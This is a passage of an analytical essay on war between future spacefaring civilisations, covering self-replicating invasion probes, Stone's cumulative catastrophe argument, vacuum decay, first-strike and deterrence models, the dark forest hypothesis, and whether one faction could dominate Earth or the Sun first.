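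If a 1,000-tonne ship braked at 10 m/s² and all the energy it lost came out as visible light, equally in every direction, it would look about a million times fainter at the start of the burn than the faintest star the naked eye can see. Large survey telescopes on Earth can already detect objects that faint.

The fleet also has to bring its own supplies. *colder war* quotes an analysis from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*, in which an invader has no supply lines to protect because it carries everything, and cannot live off the land until it has won. Carrying everything greatly increases the mass at launch. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, each tonne that comes to rest after travelling at 0.5c requires about 670 tonnes at launch, rising to about 450,000 tonnes at 0.8c.

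An invader could instead build an industry on arrival, but the defender has had first choice of the accessible material and already has factories running nearby. Millidge adds that an invasion ship is a delicate machine. Damage that would hardly affect a projectile, which only has to hit something, could leave the ship unable to build anything.

### One small probe

A 30-gram probe avoids most of these problems. On the same assumptions about braking, it would be 33 million times dimmer than the 1,000-tonne ship, and a telescope would need a mirror about 5,800 times as wide to collect as much light from it. That means a mirror tens of kilometres across. A defender with a Dyson swarm could presumably build one, but would need enough of them to watch the whole sky. (A probe that brakes with a rocket would be easier to see, because it needs far more than 30 grams of fuel and sends its exhaust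 towards the target.)

Millidge expects invaders to come as small self-replicating probes that slip through gaps in the defender's sensors and look for places to replicate. Wreckage from earlier bombardment would be a good site because it contains concentrated metals. Once established, the probes could scout targets for the next wave of projectiles, send copies to other undefended places and eventually build beam weapons. He compares the result to an infection that is hard to clear completely.

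A defender's best protection against a distant attacker is that the attacker's information is out of date. A beam fired from inside the system would remove that protection. From 30 AU, roughly Neptune's distance from the Sun, the attacker's information would be only about eight hours old when the beam arrived. A habitat that changed its speed by 1 m/s would be 30 km from where the attacker expected it, compared with up to 630,000 km if the attacker were 10 light years away. The defender therefore has to stop the probe while it is still small.

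### Replication against detection

If a colony doubles its mass every T years, it grows from mass m to mass M in

T × log₂(M/m)

Suppose a colony starts as a 30-gram self-replicating probe and doubles in mass every month. It reaches 1,000 tonnes after 25 doublings, or about two years. Suppose also that the defender's sensors can first detect the colony at that size, and that it becomes too strong to remove at 10¹⁵ kg, about the mass of a small asteroid. The defender then has 30 doublings, or two and a half years, to find and destroy it. Sensors that could detect a colony a thousand times smaller would add only ten months. The doubling time matters much more, since a colony that doubled once a year would give the defender 30 years.

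Nobody knows what doubling time is possible. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculated that a colony of a billion kilograms could take Mercury apart in about four years if it doubled every month, but did not account for getting rid of heat. The detailed 1980 design that Armstrong and Sandberg cite needed 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, 30 doublings would take 15,000 years, so a defender that searched its system once every thousand years would win easily.

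Heat also reveals a colony. An object 10 km wide at 30 AU absorbs about 120 megawatts of sunlight, so a colony on it that used as much power again would double the heat it gives off. At 1,000 AU, the same object absorbs only about 110 kilowatts, and even a small factory would stand out. The best hiding places are therefore poorly suited to rapid growth. They are dark, so a colony there needs its own fuel, and cold, so its waste heat is conspicuous.

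There may also be few enough hiding places for defenders to watch. Hanson (2015), in *Beware general visible prey*, worried that future predators could hunt down every refuge in the solar system. He counted about a hundred billion comets around the Sun and thought predators could map and track them all. If he is right, invading probes would also have little hope of hiding.

A head start can give the defender a very large advantage while both sides are growing. If two factions' probes double every month and one lands a year before the other, it has about 4,000 times as much industry as its rival when the rival arrives. After six years it could have built the lightest possible Dyson swarm. But if the doubling time is 500 years, a year's lead is worth only about 0.1%, and the two sides would be almost equally strong. Whether the first arrival can keep a star therefore depends partly on how its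 lead compares with the doubling time, though much of the reasoning about races assumes that it can. Millidge expects short wars where colonisers reach a galaxy at about the same time, and very few successful invasions after that.

A mature defender's lead is only useful if its sensors keep working. Millidge thinks tracking every significant concentration of mass and energy would be relatively easy in peacetime but much harder under constant bombardment. Between neighbouring stars, the most dangerous attack would probably use beams to wreck the swarm, then probes that settle in the warm, metal-rich debris, where their heat would be hard to pick out.

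An attacker might also send hostile software or persuasive ideas instead of hardware. These travel at the speed of light and need no braking, but they work only if someone at the destination runs or believes them. Millidge leaves this kind of attack out of his analysis but expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because cryptography favors them when the two sides are evenly matched.

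### Stross's griefers

The science fiction writer Charlie Stross proposed a much worse kind of replicator. He called its makers "griefers", a word from online games for players who enjoy ruining the game for everyone else. Cooper, in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, sets out the plan in four steps:

1. Build a self-replicating probe.
2. Program it to find systems with plenty of planetary material and turn that material into solar-powered computers that surround the star.
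3. Have the computers search nearby stars for oxygen, artificial radio signals and other signs of life.
4. When they find any, aim lasers powered by the whole output of the star at the planet.

According to Cooper, the lasers could hit targets hundreds of light years away and destroy an Earth-sized planet in less than an hour. Tearing the planet apart would take much longer, almost a week of a Sun-like star's full output. But ten seconds of that output would be enough to boil the planet's oceans if the planet absorbed all of it (again an illustrative figure).

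Such probes could spread quickly through an empty galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 650,000 years to cross ours. It also reports the physicist Frank Tipler's view that nothing could stop the probes, so we would see the results if anyone had ever launched them. Sagan and Newman disagreed, arguing in a reply described in Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* that sensible civilisations would never build machines so much like viruses, because they would endanger their makers as well as everyone else. Stross's scenario, however, requires only one malicious builder.

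Hanson doubted that a galaxy of silent griefers would last, because probes that sometimes switched to rapid growth after gaining control of a large enough region would soon outnumber those that only kept watch. This is a good reason to doubt that griefers explain why the sky looks empty. But their victims would then face a growing civilisation of griefers instead of isolated sentries, though they might see it approaching.

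A reader of Hanson's post argued that defenders can rebuild faster than the probes can receive reinforcements, so the defenders only need to delay them. The reader also made a weaker argument, that defenders could stop the probes because an intruder must get close to something important before it can do any damage. This is wrong for Stross's probes, which shoot from other stars.

The griefers' main advantage is that they only need stars nobody is using. They could surround Earth today without meeting any resistance. If every star in the galaxy had an owner, each new probe would have to take its material from one of them.

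### Stone's cumulative argument

Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that a settled galaxy would be in danger too. He lists ten threats that might destroy a civilisation of any size, including self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligent AI and vacuum decay. He gives a 100% probability that self-replicating machines are possible and a 75% probability that they could end a galactic civilisation. He counts a civilisation as ended if most of its long-term potential is destroyed, so the machines would not have to find every survivor.

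Settling more stars protects a civilisation from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Stone argues that it also creates more independent groups, any of which could start a disaster that spreads. If each of N systems has a probability p of starting one, and they act independently, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The following illustrative table uses a p of one in a million.

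| Settled systems (N) | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | short of certainty by about one part in 10⁴³⁴ |

If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million per system, a billion systems would have an expected 1,000 catastrophes. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a chance per system of about one in 100 billion. The risk also accumulates over time, so Stone concludes that the probability of catastrophe is effectively 100% for a civilisation that lasts long enough.

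The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion needs several assumptions, and the large numbers make it very sensitive to them.

Systems that run the same AI with the same goals won't make independent choices. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no system would ever start a catastrophe and a 50% chance that each system has a two-in-a-million probability of starting one. The average is still one in a million per system, but the total risk for a billion systems falls from near certainty to 50%. Shared goals could also make things worse if they gave every system the same flaw. Stone has since called a lack of divergence between systems one of the strongest reasons to doubt his argument. Factions that leave Earth with different values would already diverge somewhat, even if each copied its own goals perfectly.

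A catastrophe will eventually happen if its probability per century stays above some fixed level, but it may never happen if that probability keeps falling. Suppose a billion settled star systems together have a 10% chance of starting a catastrophe in the first century. If the chance stays at 10% per century, the total chance of a catastrophe is above 99.99% after 100 centuries. If it halves every century, the total stays below about 20% however long the civilisation lasts. The risk might fall as inhabitants learned which experiments and machines were dangerous, or rise as they grew more powerful.

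One commenter on Stone's essay argued that humanity would almost certainly build superintelligent AI before it had an interstellar civilisation, and that this AI would control what anyone could build. Stone answered that the first self-propagating mission matters more than the finished civilisation, and that this mission might leave before such an AI existed. He accepted that faster ships could probably catch it, but said its settlers might not want an AI to govern them. Another critic thought settlement would be slow enough for very capable AI to find solutions first, provided that people had worked out how to give AI the right goals.

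Policing alone would be enough only if it were extremely reliable. To reduce the expected number of catastrophes from 1,000 to 0.01, it would have to stop all but one in every 100,000 attempts.

A probe that studies its target's defenses and redesigns itself to defeat them would have no obvious technological advantage once both sides have reached the limits of what physics allows. The defender can redesign its defenses too, with far more material to work with. Stone could not conceive of a defense against such a probe, though he admitted that most people he had talked to disagreed with him. He pointed out that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. However, countries are fixed targets at short range. A better comparison would be destroying every submarine in the ocean from another planet.

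Critics of Stone's essay attacked this assumption most directly. One noted that Stross had imagined griefers killing civilisations before they could develop advanced technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile machines and destroy their weapons early. The critic thought attackers probably would not have the advantage in space. Another commenter argued that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm is virtually invulnerable unless we are badly wrong about physics. Stone, by contrast, had suggested that attackers gain the advantage once civilisations can use a star's entire energy output.

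The commenter overstates the case for defense, because a swarm is itself an easy target for a neighbour's lasers. But an attack that can cripple one system won't necessarily spread. What matters is how many occupied systems each captured system goes on to capture. If the average is above one, an attack can sweep through the galaxy. If it is 0.9, an outbreak takes about ten systems before it dies out, and 1,000 outbreaks among a billion systems would destroy about one in 100,000 of them. (These figures are illustrative.)

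If it takes the resources of five swarms to seize a star from an equally developed defender, a single rogue system can't conquer its neighbours. But one that first filled 100 empty systems could combine their output against a neighbour, and every victory would make the next one easier. Stone later reached a similar conclusion in a sequel to the essay, writing that the basic physics probably favors defense and that self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to defend against unless they have uninhabited space to grow into. He still put the chance that some galaxy-ending threat is real at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

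Backups are another reason to doubt that an attack would be final. The first commenter pointed out that a civilisation spread over many systems could restore what it lost in one from copies in others. That works as long as the damage stays local. Ord, whose talk inspired the graph behind Stone's argument, applies the reasoning specifically to risks that nobody can defend against. For those risks, 100 billion systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of danger every century.

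### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the extreme case of a weapon with no defense. Empty space might be metastable, meaning that it withstands small disturbances but could still fall into a state of lower energy. If something tipped one small region into that state, a bubble of it would expand at practically the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached. The bubble would arrive without warning, and nothing could dodge it because it would fill all the space in its path.

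The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the vacuum is metastable, but physicists have not established this, because the inference assumes that current theory still holds at energies far beyond those of any experiment. Stone notes that even if the vacuum is metastable, calculations indicate that spontaneous decay is extremely unlikely over cosmological timescales.

Even if vacuum decay is possible, it may be impossible to trigger. Stone put the probability that it is possible at 50%, based on a survey. A critic replied that this figure was for whether decay could happen in principle, and that the survey gave a much lower probability that technology could cause it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. The critic countered with the example of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg. Physicists can describe one, but nobody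 could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg. The critic is right that being possible in theory isn't enough, but this doesn't show that technology could never trigger vacuum decay.

The weapon would be useless for conquest, since it would destroy both the attacker and the prize. Stone thinks the most likely motive for any galaxy-ending attack would be to end suffering on an enormous scale. A faction with that goal wouldn't need to survive, and might not care that its rivals could retaliate.

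### Outrunning a catastrophe

Some settlers might escape even vacuum decay by moving away fast enough, but sending probes in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would not guarantee that any survive. A commenter on Stone's essay suggested that such probes would separate at almost twice the speed of light, so no catastrophe could reach them all. Another replied that speeds don't simply add in relativity. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7c recede from each other at about 0.94c, so a signal or a bubble of vacuum decay can still travel from one to the other.

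In ordinary space, a catastrophe moving at light speed eventually catches any slower probe. If the catastrophe starts at home t years after a probe leaves at speed v, it catches the probe t/(1 − v/c) years after launch. A probe at 0.99c with a 1,000-year head start would stay ahead for 100,000 years. The first commenter concluded that civilisation might survive only as a thin shell, always moving outwards, while the catastrophe destroyed everything inside it. Self-replicating attackers are less dangerous in this respect, because they face the same speed limits as the settlers and might never catch the front.

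The accelerating expansion of space could make the escape permanent, because the later light leaves here, the fewer galaxies it can reach. Based on Ord's figures, for example, a galaxy now 10 billion light years away would be safe from anything that left here more than about 8.5 billion years from now, though settlers who left early enough could still reach it. Distance does not protect settlers in this way within the Local Group, because gravity holds its galaxies together.

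## First strikes and deterrence between star systems

A first strike, an attack meant to disarm a rival before it can attack or retaliate, can be tempting even where defense takes fewer resources than attack. Its success depends on how exposed the rival is when the weapons arrive. Millidge thinks the attacker in a war between mature galactic civilizations would lose more than it could gain, but he makes an exception for a young civilization, which a surprise attack could destroy with far fewer resources.

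### When striking beats waiting

Suppose two factions hold neighbouring stars and want nothing from each other except safety. Striking is better than waiting for one of them if

(1 − q)R + c < pD

where q is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, R the loss from retaliation if it doesn't, c the cost of striking, p the chance of being struck first, and D the loss if that happens. The left side is the expected cost of striking and the right side the expected cost of waiting.

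Suppose R and D are 100, c is 1 and p is 0.2, so that waiting has an expected loss of 20. If q is 0.9, striking has an expected loss of 11 and the faction should strike. If q is 0.5, the expected loss from striking is 51 and it should wait. The break-even value of q is 0.81. The price of weapons matters little here. At a q of 0.9, the faction should strike even if the attack costs eight times as much.

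Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, derived an equivalent condition from a model in which both sides' strikes are equally likely to succeed, and checked the proofs by computer. The model also covers the case where p depends on fear, as when a peaceful rival might strike only because it expects to be struck. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Ou's essay originally argued that this fear must grow until both sides are certain of war, but Ou withdrew that argument in a September 2026 revision.

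According to the corrected version, two similar factions either stay calm or panic immediately. Each would strike if its fear of the other exceeded a certain threshold. If the chance that the other is hostile regardless of fear is below that threshold, neither has a reason to strike out of fear, and each can work out that the same is true of the other. If the chance is above the threshold, both strike.

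The illustrative table uses the same costs as before and assumes a 20% chance that the rival will attack whatever happens. The last column adds a 50% chance that an otherwise peaceful rival will attack out of panic, which raises the total chance of attack to 60%.

| Chance that a strike disarms the rival (q) | Chance of being attacked that justifies striking | Best choice at 20% | Best choice at 60% |
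|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 11% | strike | strike |
| 0.7 | above 31% | wait | strike |
| 0.5 | above 51% | wait | strike |
| 0.3 | above 71% | wait | wait |

In the two middle rows, a faction should wait if it trusts its rival to wait, and strike if it has no idea what a frightened rival will do. Both would be better off at peace, but striking is the safer bet for each unless q is below 0.41. Peace between two factions that cannot reassure each other therefore depends on strikes being quite unreliable.

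### What distance changes

Distance makes a disarming strike harder because the attacker has to rely on old information. If it fires a beam from 10 light years away, its information is 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. To avoid retaliation, it has to destroy almost every weapon that could reach it, including any that the rival built or moved in those 20 years. For example, if it has an independent 90% chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them is about 35% for 10 launchers and 0.5% for 50.

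The attacker also cannot check the damage and fire again before the rival responds. It learns a beam's effect two light-crossing times after firing, or 20 years in this case. If surviving launchers fire beams immediately, the retaliation arrives together with the news that the strike failed. The attacker must therefore put everything it might need into the first salvo, which raises c.

A rival that is still growing is more frightening, but it is also harder to hit in time. Ou combines the chance h that a rival is hostile now with the chance g that a peaceful one becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check:

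1 − (1 − h)(1 − g)

If both chances are 10%, the total is 19%. Ou acknowledges that this makes the pessimistic assumption that any rival able to destroy others is willing to do so. Growth also helps the target. If a new settlement is very vulnerable for about 20 years, an observer 10 light years away sees the landing halfway through that period, and a beam fired at once arrives as the period ends. An attacker farther away would have to fire before seeing the landing. A faction from Earth might manage this, because it could have watched the settlers leave and worked out where they were going.

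The prospect of strong defenses later can make an early strike more tempting. A faction that expects its rival to be secure in 50 years may decide to attack before then. The temptation is greatest when the rival will become secure first. A faction that expects to be just as secure by then has less reason to worry.

### Knowing whom to blame

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can work out who attacked. With q at 0.5 and the other values as before, striking becomes worthwhile if the victim has less than a 38% chance of identifying the attacker, because the attacker's expected loss from retaliation is then smaller.

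Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* argues that the difficulty of identifying an attacker in space would undermine mutually assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because both would be destroyed. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and the isotopes in fallout identify the country that made a bomb. In space, an attacker could push an object out of the victim's own Kuiper Belt (in our system, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune) and leave no evidence pointing to another star. It could also take an object from a second system and throw it at a third, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party.

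These tricks suit slow weapons better than fast ones. A laser beam points back to its source, and a launch near light speed releases so much energy that others might see it. But a slow weapon gives the defender more time to find it. An object that falls from 40 AU without a further push takes about 46 years to reach Earth's orbit. Anonymity also requires more than one suspect. If only two factions have left Earth, each will know whom to blame, though a mistake could still start a war. With dozens of factions, an attacker could hide among them or provoke two rivals into destroying each other.

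### Retaliation after defeat

A second-strike capability consists of forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. 80,000 Hours points out that these forces don't help the victim survive, but they do raise the attacker's expected losses. A first strike is less likely to succeed because the attacker has more to find, and retaliation does more damage because more weapons come back.

Branwen suggests keeping a silent fleet in deep space that listens for a constant signal from home and sets off for revenge if the signal stops. This system is "fail deadly", because destroying the people in command triggers the attack instead of preventing it. A fleet one light year from home would detect the loss of signal a year late, and it could not tell a broken transmitter from a destroyed star system. Its builders could reduce the risk of a mistaken war by ordering it to wait several years for the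 signal to return. The delay would weaken deterrence only slightly as long as the rival believed that revenge would eventually come.

Branwen also suggests continually accelerating objects towards the rival on paths that narrowly miss, and redirecting them if war breaks out. This seems much more dangerous, because the rival would see a stream of weapons that needed only a small correction to hit it, and would have good reason to think an attack had begun. A hidden fleet avoids that provocation, but it deters only if the rival knows it exists. A faction has to prove that the fleet exists without revealing where it is, to a rival that is light years away and cannot inspect it.

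### The dark forest

The best-known argument for striking first comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. It compares civilisations to armed hunters in a dark forest who shoot anyone they find. The novel and Ou's reconstruction of it together supply the following premises:

1. The universe contains many civilisations.
2. Each civilisation puts its own survival first.
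3. Civilisations keep expanding, but the amount of matter is fixed.
4. No civilisation can verify another's intentions, because hostile ones can also send friendly messages.
5. A weak civilisation may become a dangerous one before messages can pass between them.
6. Nobody can enforce agreements, and a first strike can improve the attacker's chance of survival.

Ou proves that the desire to survive and the scarcity of resources are not enough to imply that every civilization should hide and destroy any other it discovers. Civilizations that care most about survival can still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, enforce a treaty, rely on strong defenses, or communicate often enough. The formal model does not include scarcity.

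The case for hiding is much stronger than the case for killing. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, accepts that fear of one murderous civilisation could keep others quiet, but denies that this makes it rational to become murderous. Ou's results support the distinction. Hiding is worthwhile if some civilisations are hostile, broadcasting makes discovery more likely and extinction is bad enough. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by one percentage point, and discovery raises the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. Broadcasting then adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, so a civilisation should stay silent if it considers extinction more than 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and spending resources on hiding. Killing, by contrast, is the safer choice only if strikes succeed often enough.

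Hiding may be impossible, however. Smith objects that space is mostly transparent, so the most advanced civilisations could examine every star with telescopes or probes and destroy whatever they found. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for more than two billion years, and nobody has attacked. This is good evidence against nearby hunters who kill all life, but weaker evidence against hunters who wait for signs of technology. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* notes that our radio transmissions have long been spreading through the galactic neighbourhood, but they began only a little over a century ago. An attack in response could have reached us by now only from within about 60 light years.

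Smith also asks who would do the killing if every civilisation avoided building anything large enough to see. An attacker might not need anything that large to strike a neighbouring star system, since a laser array using a tiny part of its home star's output could ruin a planet 10 light years away. Firing the laser would still risk revealing the attacker's position.

Ou's simulations suggest how much that risk matters. In the first, 100 civilisations pass on their habits to successors. When 10% are hostile and 70% of strikes succeed, hiding spreads, but the habit of striking first almost disappears among the non-hostile civilisations. Most victims haven't noticed their attackers, so destroying them removes few threats, while strikes that fail or are seen expose the attackers. Striking first survives when 30% are hostile, 95% of strikes succeed and no other civilisation can see the strikes.

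The second simulation lets civilisations grow and reason about what they find, and its results are less reassuring. Non-hostile civilisations attacked 68% of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. The overall share attacked fell from 36% to 14% when strikes were visible more often, and to 1% when strikes were 100 times as expensive. Ou presents both simulations as illustrations, and the numbers depend on their settings. The results do support Millidge's exception for young civilisations, that equals may deter each other while a strong faction still attacks a weak one.

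### Parties that nobody has seen

Survivors and third parties can make an attack much riskier. Korhonen argued that an attacker that missed even a few survivors could face retaliation from people who had learned from its technology. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) describes his second argument, that neighbouring civilisations might see the attack and join the war to protect themselves.

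Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, considered a case with only two civilisations and warned of a Hobbesian trap, in which mutual distrust drives both sides to attack. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, replied that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist. If so, something may be keeping them from attacking each other, and a newcomer could reasonably expect the same restraint. But they did not identify what prevents these attacks, and a civilisation would take a large risk by relying on a mechanism it did not know.

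Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculated how much unseen parties can disturb a decision based only on the known rival. In one example, a faction has found an aggressor that will attack in every period after the first. An attack by the aggressor succeeds 99% of the time and a strike by the faction 90% of the time. Even without an attack, the faction has a 10% chance of perishing in each period. If nobody else acts, the faction can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Its advantage from striking is m = 0.722 periods. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the faction believes, only if the chance that an unseen party acts is no more than

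m / (m + a(n − 1))

where a is the chance of surviving a period without an attack, here 0.9, and n is the number of periods after the first, here two. That gives 44.5%. For 200 later periods, the threshold falls to 3.9%. Above it, the faction could reasonably hold beliefs that make striking the worse choice, for example that an unseen party would punish an attacker and protect a peaceful faction.

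Dam does not present this as an argument for peace, because the same kind of limit applies to cooperating or doing nothing. An unseen party could even make striking safer. In another example, a strike reveals the faction to a weak attacker that has a 10% chance of destroying it. A stronger attacker is then slightly less likely to find the faction still there, which is enough for it to prefer a target elsewhere. On average, the faction is present at the start of 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

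The limit is also higher when unseen parties are far away. With six later periods, it rises from about 40% if they can respond in the first to 77% if they cannot respond until the fifth. Factions leaving Earth would probably know most of their nearby competitors, and aliens may be hundreds of millions of light years away. Fear of unseen parties would therefore restrain the first factions less than it would a civilisation in a crowded galaxy.

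### Concentrated and dispersed rivals

Branwen's *Colder Wars* makes the strongest case that space will be unstable. It lists four features that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could stop them, and the victim had too little warning to respond. Branwen argues that all four would be worse in space, where an attacker can approach from any direction and throw asteroids or moons at a planet.

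This conclusion relies on Branwen's pessimistic assumption that the attacker would have the advantage, though Branwen says this is unclear. The essay accepts that a network of telescopes and a large laser would beat any plausible fleet, since defenders can dig in underground and use oceans to absorb heat. But it points out that an asteroid could carry its own lasers, which would only need to hold out until impact.

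Sandberg and Millidge reach the opposite conclusion, largely because they imagine a different target. Sandberg argues that anyone who spreads out far enough becomes very hard to hit, but that war in Earth orbit would be extremely dangerous because everything there is so close together. He does not think safety increases steadily with distance, since better interstellar travel could make whole solar systems accessible to attackers again before civilizations spread far enough across a galaxy for distance to protect them.

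The first-strike condition can describe both views. In this illustrative table, a strike has a 90% chance of disarming a rival concentrated on a planet and a 20% chance of disarming a dispersed one. If struck, a concentrated faction loses 100 and a dispersed one loses 10. As before, c is 1 and p is 0.2.

| Faction deciding | Rival | Expected cost of striking | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
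|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | 11 | 20 | Strike |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | 81 | 20 | Wait |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | 9 | 2 | Wait |

Branwen's scenario resembles the first row of the table and Millidge's the last. Two factions that begin on planets would have to disperse to move from the first to the last, and the transition could be dangerous. When one starts to disperse, its rival has a reason to strike before a strike stops working. If one finishes dispersing first, it has little to fear from retaliation, so even a slight wish for the other's territory would make striking worthwhile. Both would be safer if they dispersed at the same pace.

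### Earth and Mars

The same ideas arise over a shorter distance in the debate about settling Mars. The argument against a colony is that communication delays would make the cultures of Earth and Mars diverge, and then their technologies. Neither planet could keep track of the other's weapons, but each would know that the other could destroy it without warning, so one would strike first.

Critics reply that Mars is never more than about 22 light minutes from Earth. News of a public invention would arrive within that time, and the distance would delay a spy's report of a secret one by no more than that. The two governments could exchange a question and an answer in 44 minutes at most. These delays are far too short to explain why technologies would diverge so dangerously. The argument is much stronger for settlements light years apart.

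The claim that there would be no warning depends on the weapon. Present spacecraft take months to reach Mars, and a defender could track them for most of the journey. One participant in the dispute suggested that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys timed to arrive together, which might overwhelm the defenses but would not conceal the ship. Much faster weapons would give less warning. For example, a projectile travelling at a tenth of light speed when Earth and Mars are 55 million kilometres apart would give about 27 minutes' warning, similar to an intercontinental missile today.

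The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, whose argument Nautilus describes, expects the fragility of space settlements to discourage war. A hole in one dome could kill thousands of colonists, so war would be too dangerous for them until people could live on Mars without domes. Earth is vulnerable too, because its gravity accelerates rocks thrown at it. But fragile cities make deterrence stable only if the weapons that protect them are somewhere else. If a colony kept its launchers under the same domes as its people, one attack could destroy both, and q would be high. With launchers scattered among the asteroids, the colony could still retaliate after losing every dome. War between Earth and Mars is therefore possible but far from inevitable, and the two planets could do much more to prevent it than factions around different stars could, because they could talk and inspect each other's weapons.

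### Scorched earth

A defender can also threaten to destroy what an invader came to take. Sandberg assumes in his analysis of settlement races that nobody can profitably seize a star someone else has claimed, partly because of this threat. A civilisation that can convert matter into energy could dissipate its resources instead of surrendering them, and the invader would have spent its own on the invasion and gained nothing.

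The threat doesn't have to cover everything. If a system is worth V to the invader, conquest costs A, and the defender is expected to destroy a share s of the value, invading pays only if

(1 − s)V > A

For example, if the system is worth 100 and conquering it takes resources worth 20, the threat deters an invader who expects to lose more than 80% of the system's value.

Destroying that much of a star is extremely difficult. Converting the Sun's entire mass into radiation within a century, for example, would produce about 6 × 10³⁷ watts, more than the starlight of our whole galaxy. A new settlement could wreck its own swarm, but an invader would still get the star and most of the planets. Sandberg's argument therefore applies to mature civilisations, and perhaps only to resources they have already extracted and stored. The threat also deters an invader only if the invader believes it. Defenders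 who could keep something by surrendering might choose that over ruin, unless they had built machines that would carry out the destruction regardless. An error in such machines could destroy the system in peacetime.

Sandberg makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. A faction might attack because it fears its rival or believes the rival's society causes terrible suffering. If the defenders destroy their own system, they give such an attacker what it wanted. 80,000 Hours suggests that an attacker with an ideological aim could often achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating, but that works only if the defender can accept the demand and survive.

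To include these motives, let B be the benefit that the attacker expects from a successful strike. Striking then beats waiting if

(1 − q)R + c < pD + qB

For a conqueror, B is the value of the captured system, which the defender can reduce by scorched earth. If the attacker only wants its rival gone, scorched earth doesn't change B, so the defender has to rely on retaliation. If that attacker also doesn't mind being destroyed, R is near zero and retaliation won't deter it either. The defender can then only make q, the attack's chance of success, so small that even this attacker would expect to fail.

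## Whether the contest is decided inside the solar system

Rivals can race for other stars only if power is still divided when interstellar travel becomes possible. Jordan Stone thinks one faction may take control long before that, by dominating either Earth or the Sun's energy. Stone has also argued that a galaxy of independent civilisations would probably destroy itself.

### Three stages of competition

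In Stone's model, factions first compete for Earth. A faction could win by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If none does, they compete for the Sun's energy, and whoever controls a Dyson swarm wins. A contest for the galaxy begins only if several factions still share the Sun's energy. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30% and the third almost nothing.

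These weights are not the chances that one faction wins each stage. Stone thinks it is unclear whether anyone will dominate Earth. He gives the last stage almost no weight because he doubts that any single actor could control a galaxy once several were competing. If power is still divided by then, he expects a race, and he is about 90% confident that an unchecked one would be a moral catastrophe. The tiny weight therefore doesn't imply that a race is unlikely. Whether one happens depends on how likely one faction is to win on Earth or around the Sun.

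### Outgrowing everyone else on Earth

A country might win the first stage without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson explains how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Economies have recently grown at roughly exponential rates, and two economies that grow at the same rate stay in the same proportion. If AI and robots can do all the work, however, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output, and larger economies may grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

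Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t the time and k a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. By the time the formula gives the larger one infinite output, the smaller one has only tripled, to 120. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, but by then the smaller economy might be a negligible share of the total. (The figures are illustrative.)

The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade with each other and together outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that to about 70%, if US output grew as much relative to the rest of the world's as Britain's did in the industrial revolution.

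Davidson takes most seriously the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the technology would spread with the sales. He concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent this spread. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to stop once AI systems do the sensitive work, since no human employees would know the secrets. In that case even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a large exception, because a country that expects to become powerless has a strong motive to strike while it still can, and Davidson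 leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use the rest to dominate others without military action. On Earth alone, a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. If the leader took the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output, the others might never catch up.

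But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Davidson leaves open whether the leader could take more.

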